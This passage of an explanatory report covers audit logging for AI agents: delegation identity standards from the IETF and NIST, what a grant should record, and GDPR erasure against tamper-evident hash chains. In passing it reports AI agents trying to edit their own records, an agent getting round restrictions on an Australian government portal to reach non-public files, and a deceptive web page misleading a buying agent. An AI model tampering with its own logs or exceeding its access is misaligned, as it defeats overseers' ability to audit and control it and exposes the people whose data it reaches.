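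Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on an IETF mailing list, asked how a chain of delegation would work if one step used a cookie, an API key or a custom session token instead of OAuth. Such a login may not include who delegated what. If the buying agent logged in to B's shop with the manager's password, B would see a login by the manager and could not link it to the grant.

On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session, but it gave the proposal one at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Speakers presented three kinds of use: agents that act for individuals, agents that set up cloud services for companies, and the auditing of audio and text. Privacy was one topic in a ten-minute overview of the architecture. The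 charter is still under discussion, so A and B have no AUDIT format to adopt.

### NIST's consultation

In the United States, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) raised similar questions about how agents differ from other software, what information is essential for identifying them, and how existing standards might have to change. One aim, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, was to trace each logged action to an agent and then to the human who delegated the authority.

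NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's report from the Authenticate 2026 conference. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said there that respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve or agents need something radically new. The larger group favoured evolving the standards.

These responses are weak evidence about firms in general, because the respondents chose to take part and Galluzzo's account doesn't give the size of either camp. Some respondents also sell what they recommend. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) describes the response from 1Password, a password management company that is developing its own identity architecture for agents. Firms that have invested in the current standards also have a reason to prefer extending them. The responses are more useful for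 the problems they describe than as a measure of how many firms hold each view.

One of those problems is that some agents log in with a person's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned NIST in a comment that every audit log then attributes the agent's actions to that person. Its members said they had seen private equity firms use AI assistants this way. A hash chain would preserve the wrong name, so the agent has to be correctly identified before its log is made tamper-proof.

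NIST took up the same problem in August in *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), which argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Fisher and Galluzzo share Zhao's worry about reflexive approvals, which they say can weaken accountability. As an alternative, they point to work on a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance and the agent may not go beyond, much like the manager's 6,500-euro grant. The Japanese technology site @IT gives a detailed account of their post.

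*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, October 2026) sets out ten principles for NIST, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter.

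The last principle would have helped with the OpenAI agents that tried to edit their own records. It would do less for firm A, because it protects the trail from B's agent but not from B itself. A hash chain that B's staff could rebuild might well meet the principle. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and then a practice guide, which will be voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

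### What a grant should record

Public services face the same questions when people send agents to apply for benefits or licences. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar where Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed existing systems. She rated national ID systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to show whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority remains "to be built".

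Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record. Applied to the parts order, the list looks like this:

| Field | The manager's grant |
|---|---|
| Principal | Firm A |
| Grantor | The manager |
| Actor | The buying agent |
| Permitted acts and limits | Buy parts for up to 6,500 euros |
| Individual or joint | The manager alone, without a second signature |
| Validity and status | Until Friday; not revoked |
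| Further delegation | Allowed, within the same limits |

The joint-signature field is easy to overlook. If A's rules required two managers to approve orders above 5,000 euros, a grant with one valid signature wouldn't authorise this order. A signed document can't settle the status field permanently, because A may revoke the grant later. Finland's Suomi.fi service deals with this by letting online services check in real time whether one person may act for another. A signed credential can be checked offline but may be out of date.

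### Why a hash can be personal data

The parts order is between two companies, but its records contain information about people. The grant names the manager, and a year of approvals would show the manager's working hours and response times. The GDPR covers this information even though it comes from the manager's job.

Suppose the manager leaves firm A and asks it to erase these records. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, for example when a firm no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right does not cover records that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Firm A can therefore keep the grant while it disputes the price with firm B. Once the claims have expired, it may have to erase the manager's name.

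An unsalted hash of the manager's email address doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with a staff list can guess the address, as with A's supplier list. Under the GDPR, information is personal if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data aren't necessarily personal for everyone who holds them. A salted hash of the address might therefore be personal data for A, which has the salt, but not for B, which doesn't.

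Erasure is also hard to reconcile with a hash chain. If A deleted the grant, the first link would fail, and if A rebuilt the chain without it, the new hashes would not match outsiders' copies. Either way, lawful erasure would look like tampering to an auditor.

### The regulators' guidelines on blockchains

The problem is worst on a public blockchain, because A can't delete anything from other people's computers. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted final guidelines on blockchain. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) describes them as a 26-page text with annexes of recommendations and definitions.

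In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May found that the final guidelines differ very little from the draft of April 2025. According to the firm, the EDPB rejects the argument that technical difficulty excuses a blockchain from the GDPR. When it announced the draft, the EDPB (2025) stated a general rule that firms should avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles.

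The guidelines also favour permissioned blockchains, where known organisations decide who may take part. In its report on the consultation responses, the EDPB (2026) kept this position despite some respondents' objections, because a permissioned blockchain makes it easier to allocate responsibilities under the GDPR. It classed the complaint that the guidelines "ban public blockchains" as a general opinion unrelated to their substance.

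This preference conflicts with the case for using public blockchains as anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a public blockchain because strangers can rely on it without first agreeing on an operator, but the EDPB wants an operator that regulators can hold responsible. Firms can avoid much of the conflict by posting only the Merkle root of a batch of salted records. The root of a batch of 100 records reveals nothing about the manager to someone who doesn't have the records.

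The problem is harder for someone who runs a recorder at home, because the blockchain account that posts the roots may belong to one identifiable person, and each posting shows when that person's agent was active. A shared service that combines many people's roots before posting would hide this, but its users would have to trust it.

### Erasing the content and keeping the chain

The simplest remedy is to keep the content out of the log from the start. A puts a salted commitment to the grant in the chain and stores the grant and its salt elsewhere:

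```
c     = H(salt ‖ grant)
entry = time, type of record, c
h1    = H(h0 ‖ entry)
```

To erase the grant, A deletes the text and the salt. The commitment c stays, so h1 and all later hashes still verify. Without the salt, nobody can test guesses about the manager's name.

It is less certain that regulators will accept this as erasure, because the GDPR doesn't define the word. In 2018 Austria's data protection authority accepted anonymisation as erasure, provided that nobody could restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The remaining entry could fail that test because it still shows that someone at A issued a grant at 09:40 on a certain day, which is enough to identify the person if A has only one purchasing manager.

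The other weakness is that deleting A's text does not delete copies held by an auditor or a cloud provider. The GDPR requires A to tell recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but A can't check that they delete their copies. It is safer to send less in the first place. In the two-sided record described earlier, B receives only a hash of the grant combined with a random number, so B doesn't learn the manager's name from it.

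### Destroying the key

A could instead encrypt each record and destroy the key when it has to erase the content. This is especially useful for backups, because A only has to destroy every copy of the key rather than find every encrypted copy of the record.

Deleting an event's key in the Flight Recorder doesn't make the event permanently unreadable, because A could derive the key again. A would have to destroy the master secret and the epoch key, and would then lose access to other events too. The recorder stores encrypted payloads outside the event records, so A could delete the one payload instead, but it would again have to search for copies.

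If each event were encrypted with an independent random key, A could erase one event at a time by destroying its key. Because the event record keeps a hash of the unencrypted payload, a predictable payload would also have to be hashed with its own random value, which A would destroy along with the key.

Key destruction also depends on the encryption staying secure for as long as copies exist. That is a reasonable assumption for backups that A will overwrite within a few years, but a much weaker one for encrypted text on a public blockchain, where anyone can keep a copy in case the encryption is later broken.

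### Signed redactions

Erasing a whole record can destroy evidence that the law doesn't require A to erase. The manager has a claim to erasure of their name, but not of the price of 500 parts. If A's gateway hashes each field separately, as in SD-JWT, A can delete the name and its salt but keep the price, and the gateway's signature still verifies.

A should then add a signed entry to the log that identifies the redacted field and gives the date and legal reason, without repeating the name. An auditor can then distinguish a documented deletion from an unexplained gap, but can't tell whether the stated reason is true. Suppose B's agent made a forbidden offer at 11 euros, and B deleted the whole offer, claiming that an employee had asked for erasure. The signed notice would still be valid. Under Zhao's rules, B's claim that it never sold below 12 euros would then be undecidable, unless A had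 kept its copy.

Two precautions make this abuse harder. B can arrange in advance that only fields about people can be redacted, not prices or quantities. It can also require a second signature from someone outside the sales team who has seen the request, such as its data protection officer. The sales team could then no longer erase an awkward offer on its own, though an outsider would still have to trust the officer.

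### Keeping records for less time

Short retention is the least technical remedy and probably the most effective, since nobody can leak or misuse a record that no longer exists. The GDPR already requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need. A could set different periods for different parts of the log:

- full prompts and tool outputs, which contain the most stray personal information, for a few months;
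- the offer, acceptance and grant until claims about the order expire;
- hashes and roots for as long as any record under them remains.

If A's agent were a high-risk system, the first period would have to be at least six months for anything in the required logs. Article 12 leaves open whether those logs must include full prompts.

Deleting prompts early limits later investigations. If B's price claim arrives after two years, A can still prove the terms, but an investigator could no longer find a hidden instruction that had misled the agent or rerun the model with the original input. For a 6,000-euro order, this limitation seems acceptable because A holds less information about employees. A hospital whose agent recommends drug doses might reasonably keep prompts longer.

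### Broad logging or surveillance

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* argues for broad logging, so that firms have evidence of who owns an agent, what it was allowed to do at the time, why each action was allowed and what the agent had read beforehand. One of its examples is an OpenAI agent that got around restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, didn't hear of it until 10 September.

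That delay is as much a reason to have someone watch the logs and tell those affected as it is to keep more logs. In another of the magazine's cases, the UK's AI Security Institute contained the incident within an hour because its monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test system.

The magazine's point about what an agent has read is stronger. If a deceptive web page leads the buying agent to accept 14 euros, the cause is in the page, and nobody knows beforehand which of a hundred pages will matter. The Hugging Face investigators likewise needed the agents' private reasoning to work out their motives, and would have learned very little from a log limited to signed offers and acceptances.

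Flanagan, writing after the San Francisco meeting, gives the example of someone with a disability who uses an agent to navigate websites. Services that can recognise the agent and link its visits may infer the disability from its use. She also notes that agents that compare prices without seeing advertisements threaten some companies' business models. Those companies would have a commercial use for any identifier that an audit rule made compulsory.

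Flanagan's remedy starts with asking why a service wants to identify an agent, because what the service needs to know depends on the reason. A shop that wants to block malicious traffic may not need to identify the agent. A service that deals with a subagent may need to know which software it is, which running copy it is, or only that it has permission. None of these requires the name of the person behind the agent.

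AUDIT's shared context shows how the two aims conflict. A reference sent with every request lets an investigator follow an order from A to B and on to the carrier. But if a patient's agent used one reference with a clinic, an insurer and an employer's leave system, it would link records that the patient had kept separate. The agent could instead use a new reference for each service and keep the list that connects them, so that only the patient could link the records. An investigator would then depend on the patient to produce the list, and a patient whose agent had committed fraud would have good reason not to.

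How much to log should therefore depend on whose activities the log exposes. A company that tests its own agents on its own computers can record everything, including their reasoning, with little harm to anyone's privacy, and the Hugging Face case shows why it should. Firms that trade with each other can keep full logs internally and share only the messages from a disputed deal. When an agent acts for a private individual, that person should hold the detailed log, and each service should keep only its own part of the transaction. This will make some frauds harder to prove. But if every service kept the full log, employers, insurers and anyone who broke in could read it too, even for the vast majority of transactions, which nobody ever disputes.
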